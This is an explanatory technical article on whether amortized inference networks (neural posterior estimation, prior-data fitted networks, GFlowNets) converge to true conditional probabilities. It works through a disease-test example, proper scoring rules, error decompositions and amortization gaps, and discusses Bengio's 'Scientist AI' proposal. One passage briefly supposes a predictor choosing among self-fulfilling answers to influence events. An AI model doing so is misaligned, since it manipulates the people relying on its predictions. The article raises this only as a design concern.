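# Convergence of learned approximate inference to true conditional probabilities

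## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to state it

Amortized inference is a technique in statistics and machine learning for estimating many conditional probabilities with little computation for each one. Examples are how likely a patient is to be ill given a test result, or which values of a physical constant are plausible given a set of measurements. Calculating such probabilities exactly often takes too much computation. Researchers instead train a neural network once, usually on simulated examples, and the trained network (an inference network) then gives an approximate answer to each new question almost immediately. Several groups of researchers hold that these answers approach the correct ones as the computation used for training grows. How strong that claim is depends on what "correct", "approach" and "computation" mean.

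### Why exact answers are expensive

Take a disease that 1% of a population has. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it, and wrongly comes out positive in 5% of the people who do not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone with a positive result is ill:

P(ill given positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The 1% is the prior probability of illness, and 0.154 is the posterior probability, which takes the evidence into account. The posterior is low because false positives outnumber true positives by more than five to one.

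The difficulty comes from the denominator, which adds up every way the test could have come out positive. Here there are two. Suppose the result also depends on thirty other conditions that the question doesn't mention, each present or absent, such as an earlier infection or a badly stored sample. The sum then has about two billion terms, one for every combination, and with a hundred such conditions it has more than 10^30. Some models have a structure that shortens the sum, but many do not. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same difficulty with wet grass in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The chance that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but finding the chance that it rained given wet grass requires a sum over all other kinds of weather and over unmentioned factors, such as a sprinkler.

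Statisticians have long had ways to avoid computing the full sum. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of samples that gradually come to follow the posterior, and variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe MCMC as accurate but sometimes very slow, and variational inference as limited by the simple form it imposes. Both methods normally start afresh with each new dataset. This is a serious handicap in fields such as climate modelling, astrophysics and genomics, where analysts may face thousands or millions of such problems (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026, *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*).

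Amortization moves computation from individual queries to training. Müller and colleagues cite speed-ups over earlier methods of more than 200 times for prediction on small datasets and more than 10,000 times for extrapolating learning curves. But the answers remain approximate, and Shreshtth and colleagues warn that their accuracy degrades on data unlike the network's training data.

### How a network could learn 0.154

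A programmer who knows the three percentages can simulate patients without applying Bayes' rule. The program makes each patient ill with probability 0.01, then makes the test positive with probability 0.9 if the patient is ill and 0.05 if the patient is healthy. Among 100,000 simulated patients, about 1,000 are ill, and about 900 of them test positive. About 4,950 of the 99,000 healthy patients also test positive.

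The network receives only the test result and outputs a probability of illness. After each patient, training compares that output with the patient's actual state using the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that state. Each ill patient with a positive result raises the network's output for "positive", and each healthy one lowers it. These changes balance when the output equals the share of ill patients among the positives, 900 out of 5,850, or 0.154, which the next section proves is where the loss is lowest. Because the simulated patients are a random sample, a network trained on these 100,000 would typically settle within about 0.005 of the right value. With ten million patients, the typical deviation shrinks to about 0.0005.

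The procedure stays the same when thirty hidden conditions affect the test. The program draws each condition at random and leaves them all out of the network's input. It never adds up the two billion terms, because combinations appear in the simulation in proportion to their probabilities.

For a single test, a table of counts would work as well as a network. A panel of forty tests has about a trillion possible patterns of results, most of which never occur in any feasible simulation. The network then has to generalise from the patterns in its training data to the rest, and it is much harder to tell whether it does so correctly.

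### The claim and the fields that rely on it

The most ambitious version of the claim is in a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own, and write that "in the limit, the outputs of the Scientist AI converge to the correct probabilities". They argue that the training objective has a single optimum, at which the network outputs exactly the desired conditional probability. They also argue that, because the training examples come from simulation, a shortage of real data does not limit the network in the way it limits one trained to imitate human text. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier essay by Bengio, similarly argues that a larger network and longer training can improve the approximation without further observations, and could in principle reduce the training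 errors to zero.

The 2025 paper's claim excludes probabilities conditional on an impossible event, because they have no defined value. With finite resources, training can also miss a mode, which is a region of high-probability hypotheses, if the network never encounters it. Bengio regards this as the most dangerous error in a safety setting, since it can make the system confidently wrong about harm. Spurious modes, where the network treats an incorrect hypothesis as plausible, worry him less because they would mostly make the system too cautious.

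More modest versions of the claim were already in use in several technical fields:

- Neural posterior estimation (NPE) serves scientists who have a simulator with unknown parameters. They draw parameters from a prior, run the simulator, and train a network on the resulting pairs to output the posterior over the parameters for any data. The disease example is a tiny case of it.
- A prior-data fitted network (PFN) trains on whole artificial datasets. It sees all but some of the entries in a dataset and predicts those held back. What it learns to approximate is the posterior predictive distribution, the prediction obtained by averaging over all hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability.
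- A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for instance a causal graph edge by edge, and aims to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. For a patient with a positive test the scores would be 0.009 for "ill" and 0.0495 for "healthy", and a perfectly trained GFlowNet would output "ill" 15.4% of the time.

GFlowNets matter to the Scientist AI proposal because they don't need samples from the posterior, only a score that can be computed for one hypothesis at a time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have so far handled only short, domain-specific theories, using networks much smaller than those of frontier AI systems.

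*Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) carefully states what these fields share. If the training loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution minimises it on average, then perfect convergence yields the correct posterior. This leaves open whether an actual training run comes close to perfect convergence.

### Correct relative to what

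"Correct" could refer to either of two distributions. The target posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, the prior and the available data. The data-generating distribution produces events in the world. In the example above, the two match only if the three percentages are right.

Suppose a clinic serves a group in which 5% of people have the disease, while the simulation still assumes 1%. A patient there who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.045 / 0.0925, or about 0.486. The network trained on the simulation still converges to 0.154, and further training does not correct this error.

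Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor approximates the target posterior for a fixed dataset, and gets closer to it with more compute, not more data. They accept that the target can be mistaken if the model is wrong, the prior is bad or there is too little data. The "correct probabilities" of the 2025 claim are therefore correct relative to a set of assumptions.

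Even with a perfect model, the two distributions differ, because finite data are rarely enough to identify a single hypothesis. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting loss the context error. Exact Bayesian inference has this error too, so it should not be attributed to the inference network.

### Four senses of "approach"

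Let p(x) be the target posterior's answer to query x and q(x) the network's output after a given amount of training. The query distribution λ describes how often each query occurs. The KL divergence from p(x) to q(x) is the average extra log loss from using q(x) when p(x) is correct, and it is zero only when the two agree. "Converges" can mean that any of the following happens as training compute grows.

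| Sense | What shrinks to zero | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| In average KL divergence | The KL divergence, averaged over queries drawn from λ | Large errors on queries too rare to affect the average |
| In probability over queries | The share of queries, under λ, with an error above any fixed size | Errors of any size on a shrinking set of queries, which may change as training goes on |
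| For each query | The error on every single query, taken by itself | Very different speeds, so that at any given moment some query may still be badly wrong |
| Uniformly over all queries | The largest error on any query | Only errors below a common bound, which itself shrinks |

In the disease test, a network that converges in one sense converges in all four, because there are only two possible queries, "positive" and "negative", and both are reasonably common. When there are more queries than training can cover, a network can converge in some senses but not others.

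Convergence in average KL divergence implies convergence in probability over the same λ, because sizeable errors on a sizeable share of queries would keep the average from approaching zero. It does not imply convergence for each query. Uniform convergence is the strongest sense when errors are measured as differences in probability, but even it does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because log loss is unbounded and can be very large when a network gives almost no probability to a possible outcome.

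Most training objectives in the field are averages. Müller and colleagues explain, for example, that the loss of a PFN equals the average KL divergence from the true posterior predictive distribution plus a constant. But a scientist with one observed dataset needs the approximation to be accurate for that dataset. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) points out that, in a method that combines several learned conditional distributions, the posterior for the observed data may concentrate where the network is less accurate, even though the error across the training simulations is small.

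In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues assume, without proof, convergence in probability over the queries that arise in deployment. A proof elsewhere in the paper uses convergence for each query, which they derive from the uniqueness of the optimum and "enough computation".

The uniform statements that exist concern what networks can represent. Shreshtth and colleagues state the universal approximation theorem in this form. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

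### What compute buys, and where error comes from

Training compute can go into a larger network, more training steps or more simulated examples. These purchases act on different parts of the error, which Hülskamp and colleagues separate as follows. Let R be the average log loss over the training distribution. The amount by which a trained network's R exceeds that of the target posterior is exactly the average KL divergence between the two, and it splits into three differences:

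- optimisation error = R(trained network) − R(best weights for the simulated sample)
- estimation error = R(best weights for the simulated sample) − R(best weights available)
- approximation error = R(best weights available) − R(target posterior)

All three can occur in the disease test. If the network has no input for the test result, it has to give everyone the same number, and the best single number is 0.01. That is approximation error, and only a different network removes it. A network that settles on 0.158 because its simulated sample happened to contain a few too many ill patients shows estimation error, which more simulation would reduce. And if training starts from an output of 0.5 and stops when the output for "positive" has come down to 0.3, the remainder is optimisation error. (This last term can occasionally be negative, because a run that stops early may do better on new patients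 than the weights that fit the sample best.)

Extra compute can go towards more simulated examples, a larger network or more training steps, and adding examples has the most predictable effect. In theory, estimation error should fall in inverse proportion to the number of training datasets, and Hülskamp and colleagues measured roughly that rate in small PFNs. A larger network can lower approximation error. More training steps are meant to lower optimisation error, but Hülskamp and colleagues stress that for large networks, whose loss surface is not convex, neither longer training nor greater size is guaranteed to do so. A claim that error converges with more compute therefore needs a rule for dividing the compute among examples, network size and training steps.

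Query mismatch, another source of error, arises when the queries in use differ in frequency from those in training. Only about 6% of the simulated patients test positive. Suppose a network is right about negative results but gives 0.10 for positive ones, and a specialist clinic sees only people from the same population who have tested positive. The correct answer is still 0.154, but the network's average KL divergence at the clinic is 17 times what it was in training. Some queries in use may never occur in the training distribution, and the training loss does not constrain the network's output for those queries.

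A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the data-generating distribution, as when the simulation fixes the prevalence at 1% but the clinic's true figure is 5%. A perfectly trained network would still output 0.154 in that clinic. More compute would not change the target posterior, but a modeller could change it by treating the prevalence as unknown and inferring it from the clinic's records.

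## Why the lowest possible loss is reached only at the true posterior

The argument for convergence starts from the fact that the usual training losses reach their lowest value only at the target posterior p. The proof differs between networks that learn from simulated examples (NPE and PFNs) and networks that learn from a score (GFlowNets). Neither case requires knowing p beforehand.

### Learning from simulated pairs

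Take a single query x with possible answers y, such as "ill" and "healthy". The correct probabilities are p(y|x) and the network outputs q(y|x). The log loss is −log q(y|x) for whichever answer occurs, so its average over many cases with this query is

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

The sum −Σ p log p is the entropy of the posterior. Even someone who knew the correct probabilities would incur this loss, because the answer is uncertain, and nothing the network does can change it. The sum Σ p log(p/q) is the KL divergence from p to q. Averaging over queries drawn from the query distribution λ gives

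expected log loss = average entropy of the posterior + average KL divergence from p to q

The logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = q/p and average over p, the average of log(q/p) is at most zero, because the probabilities in q and p each add up to one. The KL divergence is the negative of this average, so it is never negative, and it equals zero only if q and p agree on every answer.

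In the disease test, the correct probability of illness after a positive result is 0.154, and the entropy of that posterior is 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that answers 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats on positive results, 0.26 above the minimum. But only 5.85% of simulated patients test positive, so if the network gives the correct probability after negative results, the error raises its average loss over all patients by only about 0.015 nats, from 0.033 to 0.048.

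During training the programmer sees only the total loss. The minimum, which is the average entropy, is easy to work out here as 0.033, but in a realistic problem it is about as hard to compute as the posterior itself. A final loss of 0.048 could then come from a faulty network or from a perfect network on a slightly noisier problem.

The derivation averages over p, which nobody can sample from directly. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) explains that simulation avoids this problem because the order of drawing doesn't matter. A program that draws a patient's illness and then the test result produces pairs with the same frequencies as one that draws the result first and then draws the illness from the posterior. The illness of every simulated patient with a positive result is therefore a sample from the posterior for "positive".

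This works only if the pairs come from the assumed model, and a programmer can break that condition by accident. Suppose the simulation produces too few positive results, so the programmer makes half of the simulated patients ill. For a positive result, the network will then converge to 94.7%, the correct posterior for a disease that half the population has. Discarding most of the negative results after the simulation avoids this error, because the share of ill patients among the positives stays at 15.4%.

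PFNs use the same decomposition with the posterior predictive distribution in place of p. Suppose a clinic's prevalence is either 1% or 5%, with equal prior probability, and the network receives the record of one earlier patient, who was ill. That record makes 5% five times as probable as 1%, so the next patient is ill with probability (1/6) × 0.01 + (5/6) × 0.05, or about 0.043. The simulation draws a prevalence, then two patients, and leaves the prevalence out of the network's input. The first patient is ill with probability 0.03 and both are ill with probability 0.0013, so when the first is ill, the second is ill with probability 0.0013 / 0.03, which is also about 0.043. The simulation does the averaging over hypotheses, and the network never has to represent the prevalence. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) proves that in classification generally,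 the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss of all possible conditional probability functions.

### Which losses and which queries

A loss is strictly proper if its average is lowest only at the true distribution. Log loss is one example, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), which reviews the theory, gives the Brier score as another. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. If the true probability is p and the network outputs q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p.

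A small change to the loss function can remove this property. If training used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the expected loss would be p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 for any p below one half. A perfectly trained network would then assign zero probability to illness for every patient with a positive test.

Some other losses recover only a summary of the posterior. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, list several for networks that estimate a numerical parameter. With squared error the best output is the posterior mean, and with a quantile loss it is the chosen quantile. A network trained with squared error can therefore output the exact mean without showing whether the posterior has one peak or two. For a yes-or-no question, the mean determines the whole posterior, so the Brier score is enough to recover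 it.

Strict propriety applies to one query at a time, but training minimises an average over queries. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues connect the two through a property they call average optimality. A rule that is best for each query also minimises the weighted average, whatever positive weights the queries have. So λ does not affect where the minimum lies if the network is flexible enough to treat each query separately. For example, the ideal network is the same for a clinic that sees mostly positive results and a screening programme that sees mostly negative ones.

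The loss does not constrain the network's output for a query with zero weight, so the training queries have to cover every query of interest. With continuous data, such as a blood measurement, any single exact value has zero weight, so a minimiser can differ from the true posterior, but only on a set of values with total probability zero. This is harmless if both the posterior and the network's output vary continuously with the data, because if they agree at neighbouring values, they must also agree at the value itself.

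### Learning from an unnormalised score

Simulated pairs are of little use for finding which theory explains one large, fixed body of observations, because a program that draws theories from the prior and simulates data from each would almost never reproduce those observations. But a program can often score any single theory by multiplying its prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the observations under that theory. The posterior is the only probability distribution proportional to this score. Bengio and colleagues' uniqueness claim for the posterior over theories rests on that fact.

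GFlowNets turn proportionality into a training loss. The most direct version is the trajectory-balance loss of Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. The sequence of steps that builds an object x is called a trajectory, τ. The network has three learned parts:

- a forward policy, which gives the probability of each possible next step
- a backward policy, which gives the probability of each possible last step for an object that is complete or partly built
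- a number Z, which estimates the sum of the scores of all objects

Write P_F(τ) for the product of the forward probabilities along a trajectory, P_B(τ|x) for the product of the backward ones, and R(x) for the score of the finished object. The loss for that trajectory is

L(τ) = ( log [ Z × P_F(τ) / ( R(x) × P_B(τ|x) ) ] )²

If this loss is zero, then Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ|x). Suppose that holds for every trajectory, and add up the equation over all trajectories that end in the same object x. On the left, the forward probabilities add up to the total probability that the network produces x. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to one, because taking x apart must follow some trajectory. This leaves

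Z × (probability of producing x) = R(x)

Summing over all objects then shows that Z is the sum of their scores R(x). The network therefore produces each object x with probability R(x)/Z, which is the posterior.

Many trajectories can lead to one object, so the backward policy divides the object's score among them. For example, a graph with edges a and b can be built by adding a first or b first. If its score is 6 and the backward policy splits it evenly, each of the two trajectories is assigned 3. Without the split, each would be assigned the full 6, and the network would produce the graph twice as often as it should.

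In the disease test, each object takes a single step to build. The scores given earlier, 0.009 for "ill" and 0.0495 for "healthy", sum to 0.0585, which is the correct Z and the denominator in Bayes' rule. Suppose the network gives "ill" a probability of 0.5. With the correct Z, the loss is 1.39 on "ill" and 0.28 on "healthy". Lowering Z to 0.018 reduces the loss on "ill" to zero but raises the loss on "healthy" to 2.9. Both losses are zero only when the network gives "ill" a probability of 0.154 and Z is 0.0585. A network that answers many queries takes the query as an additional input and needs a separate Z for each one.

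For the theorem to hold, Whitammer and colleagues require every score to be positive, and the sampler that picks training trajectories must give each trajectory a positive probability. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) shows why the sampler matters. The loss cannot be negative, so if its average is zero under a sampler that reaches every trajectory, it must be zero on each one. In practice, the sampler usually changes with the current forward policy, so trajectories that the policy rarely takes can contribute almost nothing to the average. A later section covers how this affects a finite training run.

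Only the distribution over finished objects is unique here. Several forward policies can produce it, differing for instance in how often they add edge a first, and the forward policy is unique only when the backward policy is fixed. Bengio and colleagues want a unique solution for safety, so that a system can't choose among equally good answers. Letting the order of construction vary is compatible with this aim because it doesn't change the probabilities of the answers.

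No real run reaches a loss of exactly zero, so it matters what a small loss implies. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the error of the sampler by the square root of the loss. For trajectory balance the bound is

KL(q to p) + KL(p to q) ≤ c × √(C × average loss)

Here c, which is at most 2, measures how much trajectory frequencies under the forward policy differ from those obtained by drawing an object from the target and taking it apart with the backward policy. The coverage factor C compares the trajectories whose frequencies differ with those the training sampler draws, and it is infinite if the sampler cannot draw one of them. In the disease test, with an answer of 0.5, the correct Z and training samples drawn from the network itself, c is 0.69, C is 1 and the average loss is 0.83. The bound is then 0.63 nats, and the true value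 is 0.59. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of the loss, halving the bound with c and C fixed requires cutting the loss to a quarter.

### Reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Training with log loss on simulated pairs minimises the forward divergence, which averages log(p/q) over answers drawn from p. Variational inference usually minimises the reverse divergence, which averages log(q/p) over answers drawn from the network's output distribution, q. If the network answers 0.5 after a positive test, the forward divergence is 0.26 nats and the reverse is 0.33 nats. Both divergences are zero only when q = p.

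The reverse divergence also contains the unknown p, but we can replace p with the score, which is the prior times the likelihood. This changes the objective by −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the query's evidence under the model. That term doesn't depend on the network, so the minimum stays at p.

Trajectory balance is closely related to the reverse KL divergence. Whitammer and colleagues compare the two when the backward policy is fixed, Z is known and trajectories are drawn from the current forward policy. The expected gradient of the trajectory-balance loss then equals that of the reverse KL divergence between the distributions over trajectories, up to a constant factor. Near the optimum, trajectory balance gives a less noisy estimate of that gradient. It can also use trajectories from other samplers, which Bengio and colleagues value because training can then concentrate on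 regions where the current approximation is poor.

| Objective | What the modeller must be able to do | Source of training examples | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on simulated pairs | Simulate from the model | The assumed model | Average entropy of the posterior (0.033 in the disease test) |
| Trajectory balance | Score any finished object | Any sampler that can produce every trajectory | Zero |
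| Reverse KL divergence, computed from the score | Score any hypothesis | The network's own output, for queries from any source | Average of −log P(x) (0.22 in the disease test) |

The modeller knows the lowest value in advance only for trajectory balance. Mittal and colleagues stress a different advantage of reverse KL divergence. Because the network supplies the hypotheses, the datasets may come from anywhere, including the real world, even if the assumed model doesn't describe them well. The network still learns the posterior that the assumed model implies for those datasets.

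The forward and reverse objectives have the same minimum only if the network can output p. If its outputs are restricted to a family that excludes p, different approximations minimize the two objectives. *Forward Amortized Inference for Likelihood-Free Variational Marginalization* (Ambrogioni, Berezutskaya and colleagues, 2018) proves, for example, that when the family treats all variables as independent, minimizing the forward divergence still recovers each variable's marginal distribution, but minimizing the reverse divergence may not.

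### Questions with an impossible premise

All of these proofs assume that the posterior exists. The probability of illness given evidence x is P(ill and x) / P(x). If x is impossible under the model, both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined. For example, suppose the model of the disease test allows only positive and negative results. No simulated patient has an inconclusive result, so every output from 0 to 1 for the probability of illness given that result produces the same training loss.

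With a score, the problem has the same cause but takes a different form. Both "ill" and "healthy" now score zero, so no distribution is proportional to the scores, and the trajectory-balance loss would divide by zero. Smoothing constants can relax the requirement of positive scores (Whitammer et al.), but here they would only hide the problem. If the programmer adds the same tiny constant to both scores, the network converges to 0.5, which comes from the constant and carries no information about the disease.

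An exact reading on a continuous scale also has probability zero, but it is not impossible in this sense. For such readings, statisticians use probability densities in Bayes' rule, and the ratio is well defined wherever the reading's density is positive.

Bengio and colleagues treat impossible premises as the one exception to uniqueness and compare this exception to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that a system free to give any answer could choose its answers to influence events, for example by selecting among predictions that would each come true once announced. They therefore want every query to be consistent and propose rejecting queries whose premise is impossible or has a probability below some small threshold.

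That remedy has two drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues also want to ask hypothetical questions, such as how likely an event is if nobody ever reads the system's answer, to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. They acknowledge that such a premise may contradict the training data, which would bring back the indeterminacy. A threshold also requires an estimate of the premise's probability. Trajectory balance provides one, since Z for a query equals P(x) when the scores are prior times likelihood. But this estimate comes from the same training run and may be poor for rare premises.

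The boundary between impossible and improbable is also not very sharp in practice. A premise with a probability of one in a billion has a well-defined posterior. But if training queries occur as often as the model implies, an error of one nat on that query raises the average loss by a billionth of a nat, which is too small a change to detect in training.

### From a unique minimum to a trained network

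Bengio and colleagues go from the uniqueness of the solution to the claim that with larger networks they will "always get improvements in performance". The proofs in this section don't support "always", because they identify the network that perfect training would produce, and they would hold even if every training run stopped far from it.

Nagler says that normally no setting of a real PFN's weights reproduces the posterior predictive exactly. Developers also train large PFNs in a single pass over the simulated datasets, and he says this never reaches the maximum of the likelihood on those datasets.

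In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, networks trained on two objectives with the same ideal minimum sometimes had very different errors. The networks were trained with either the forward or the reverse divergence, using the same problems, transformer architecture and flexible family of output distributions (normalizing flows). The experiments then measured the squared error of their predictions. For estimating the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian, the errors were nearly equal, at 102.8 with the forward divergence and 102.5 with the reverse. For linear regression with 100 inputs, they were 43.3 and 29.4, while a standard MCMC method reached 18.7. For nonlinear regression with a single input, they were 16.1 and 0.39, with MCMC at 0.37. These figures don't measure distance from the posterior, and a network can predict well after finding only part of it. Still, the forward-trained network's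 error on nonlinear regression was about 40 times that of MCMC, which suggests that it was not near the shared minimum.

Any guarantee about training needs further assumptions. Hu and colleagues provide one for GFlowNets, based on the fact that gradient descent can only correct errors that some small change of the weights would reduce. The remaining error does not contribute to the gradient, so training can stop with a loss well above zero. They call the largest such remainder the parameterization incompleteness, ε. It is zero for a model that stores a separate adjustable number for every step in a finite problem, but may be positive for a neural network.

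With ε defined this way, they prove that after T training steps the expected loss is at most of order ε² + 1/T, and the sampler's expected error, measured by the two-way KL divergence above, is at most of order ε + 1/√T. Both bounds require a smooth loss, a training sampler that is fixed or changes in a controlled way, and a backward policy that is fixed or trained on the same loss. The bound on the sampler's error also requires a coverage factor that stays bounded throughout training. Training for longer shrinks only the terms that contain T, so reducing ε requires a different network.

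## What a network can represent, and at what cost

Changing the network lowers the remaining error only if the new network can closely approximate the target posterior. Its output format limits which distributions it can express, and the layers before the output limit how well it can match a distribution to each query. Even when a suitable network exists in principle, it may need more weights than any computer could store.

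### Output formats that exclude the answer

Many inference networks output one mean and one variance for each unknown quantity, which treats the unknowns as independent. Suppose the target posterior is a Gaussian over two unknowns, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Such posteriors arise when data determine the difference between two quantities much better than either one alone.

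If training minimises the reverse KL divergence, a standard rule gives the best independent approximation (Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, state it in a general form). The rule takes the logarithm of the posterior density, averages it over the approximation for z₂, and exponentiates the result to get the approximation for z₁. Here the log density, up to a constant, is

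−(z₁² − 1.8 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.38

Averaging over z₂ replaces it with its mean, m₂, in the middle term and turns the last term into a constant. The result is a Gaussian for z₁ with mean 0.9 m₂ and variance 0.19. By symmetry, z₂ has mean 0.9 m₁ and the same variance. The two equations for the means hold only if both means are zero, which is correct, but the variances are 0.19 when they should be 1. The variance of z₁ would be 0.19 if z₂ were known. An interval that should contain z₁ 95% of the time contains it only 61% of the time.

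| | Target posterior | Best fit, reverse KL | Best fit, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of z₁ | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of z₁ + z₂ | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Variance of z₁ − z₂ | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Divergence that remains (nats) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Minimizing the forward divergence recovers each variable's variance but gives the difference between them ten times its true variance. In both cases, 0.83 nats is the minimum over the whole family, so longer training, more examples or a larger network cannot reduce it.

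In this example, one extra output for the correlation removes the error. For 100 unknowns, a full Gaussian needs 5,050 variances and covariances. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) train a single network that takes a description of a model along with the data and outputs a Gaussian. They report competitive accuracy on benchmarks with much less computation per query than an MCMC method. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so no choice of network weights can bring it close to a posterior with two well-separated peaks. Normalizing flows and outputs divided into many bins can represent such posteriors, but they need more computation.

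The universal approximation theorem doesn't remove this restriction, because it concerns only how closely a network can match the function from the query to the output numbers. In the example, the ideal function under reverse KL returns 0.19, and a wider network only gets closer to 0.19.

### Sharing one network across all queries

A network can also miss the best distribution that its output format allows. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate this failure from the previous one. For a given query, let q* be the member of the output family with the lowest reverse KL divergence from the posterior p. Then

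- approximation gap = KL(q* to p)
- amortization gap = KL(q to p) − KL(q* to p)

In the Gaussian example, the approximation gap is 0.83 nats. A network that outputs variances of 0.3 instead of 0.19, the optimal value within the approximating family, adds an amortization gap of 0.12 nats, even though 0.3 is closer to the true variance of 1.

The amortization gap can come from any or all of the three errors distinguished earlier. A network may miss q* because it is too small (approximation error), because it was trained on too few examples (estimation error) or because training stopped early (optimisation error).

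Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which generate images from hidden variables and use an inference network to infer those variables from an image. To find q*, they optimised the output distribution separately for each of 1,000 training images (100 for the photographs). They used two output families, independent Gaussians and a more flexible family based on normalizing flows with auxiliary variables.

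| Images | Output family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Independent Gaussians | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Independent Gaussians | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Small photographs | Independent Gaussians | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Small photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

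On the photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap, but the amortization gap, which was already the larger of the two, grew. With independent Gaussians, a larger inference network reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing.

The approximation gaps in this table are probably smaller than they would be for a fixed scientific model. A variational autoencoder learns the image model together with the inference network, so the image model adapts to have posteriors that suit the output family. The digit model trained with independent Gaussians had a gap of 1.43 nats. Training with the flexible family did not push the digit model to suit independent Gaussians, and the best independent Gaussians missed its posteriors by about 24.6 nats. In neural posterior estimation, the scientist fixes the model in advance, so it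 cannot adapt this way.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that making the inference network too expressive can lead it to fit its training queries closely but generalise worse to new ones. Instead of enlarging the network, *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) tries changing its weights for each query, still within a single pass.

### What the network has to see

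Some amortization gaps occur because the network lacks input it needs, and making the network larger cannot close them. Margossian and Blei study networks that receive one observation at a time and output a distribution for its hidden variable. They prove that such a network can match the best independent approximation in "simple hierarchical models", where each observation depends only on its own hidden variable and on parameters shared by all observations. Outside this class, such a network cannot match it in general.

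One example has a shared parameter and 10,000 observations. The best mean for the hidden variable behind observation xₙ is a constant times (xₙ − x̄), where x̄ is the average of all the observations, and the best variance is the same for every observation. Three learned numbers can therefore replace 10,000 separate fits. But one of those numbers depends on x̄, so they are right only for this dataset. A network meant for new datasets must take the other observations as input along with xₙ.

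In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state depends on the one before it, so two days with the same reading can have different posteriors if the readings on neighbouring days differ. A network that receives only the day's reading must give the same output for both days. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models, no function of only part of the data is enough. In a simpler time series, where the only other reading that matters is the previous one, a network with hidden layers of width 4 closed the gap when it received both readings, but a network of width 20 that received only the current reading did not.

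"Closing the gap" here means matching the best independent approximation. In the two-variable Gaussian, a network with no amortization gap would still output a variance of 0.19.

Networks that accept whole datasets usually compress them into a summary first, which can lose information. For example, the average of the data is enough to infer the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, but not to infer an unknown variance. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* proposes a diagnostic that separates errors in the summary from errors in the part of the network that turns the summary into a posterior. Without it, a developer could waste compute enlarging the wrong part.

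*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) quantifies the error from a common form of compression. Neural processes are networks that encode each data point and average the codes. The paper studies how well they approximate inference in a Gaussian process, a prior over functions whose posterior can be computed exactly. In a one-dimensional case, averaging leaves an amortization gap in the variance that shrinks as 1/n for n data points. If the network also averages products of features, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In experiments, the gap fell roughly as n^−0.81 without the products and n^−1.75 with them. The paper also identifies an error that it calls label contamination, part of which does not shrink as n grows.

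### Graphs that a GFlowNet cannot tell apart

GFlowNets often build graphs, and they often use a graph neural network to choose the next edge. Such a network describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. If every node in a graph has the same number of neighbours and starts with the same label, they all get the same description. The network then gives every possible new edge the same probability, even if the edges lead to different graphs.

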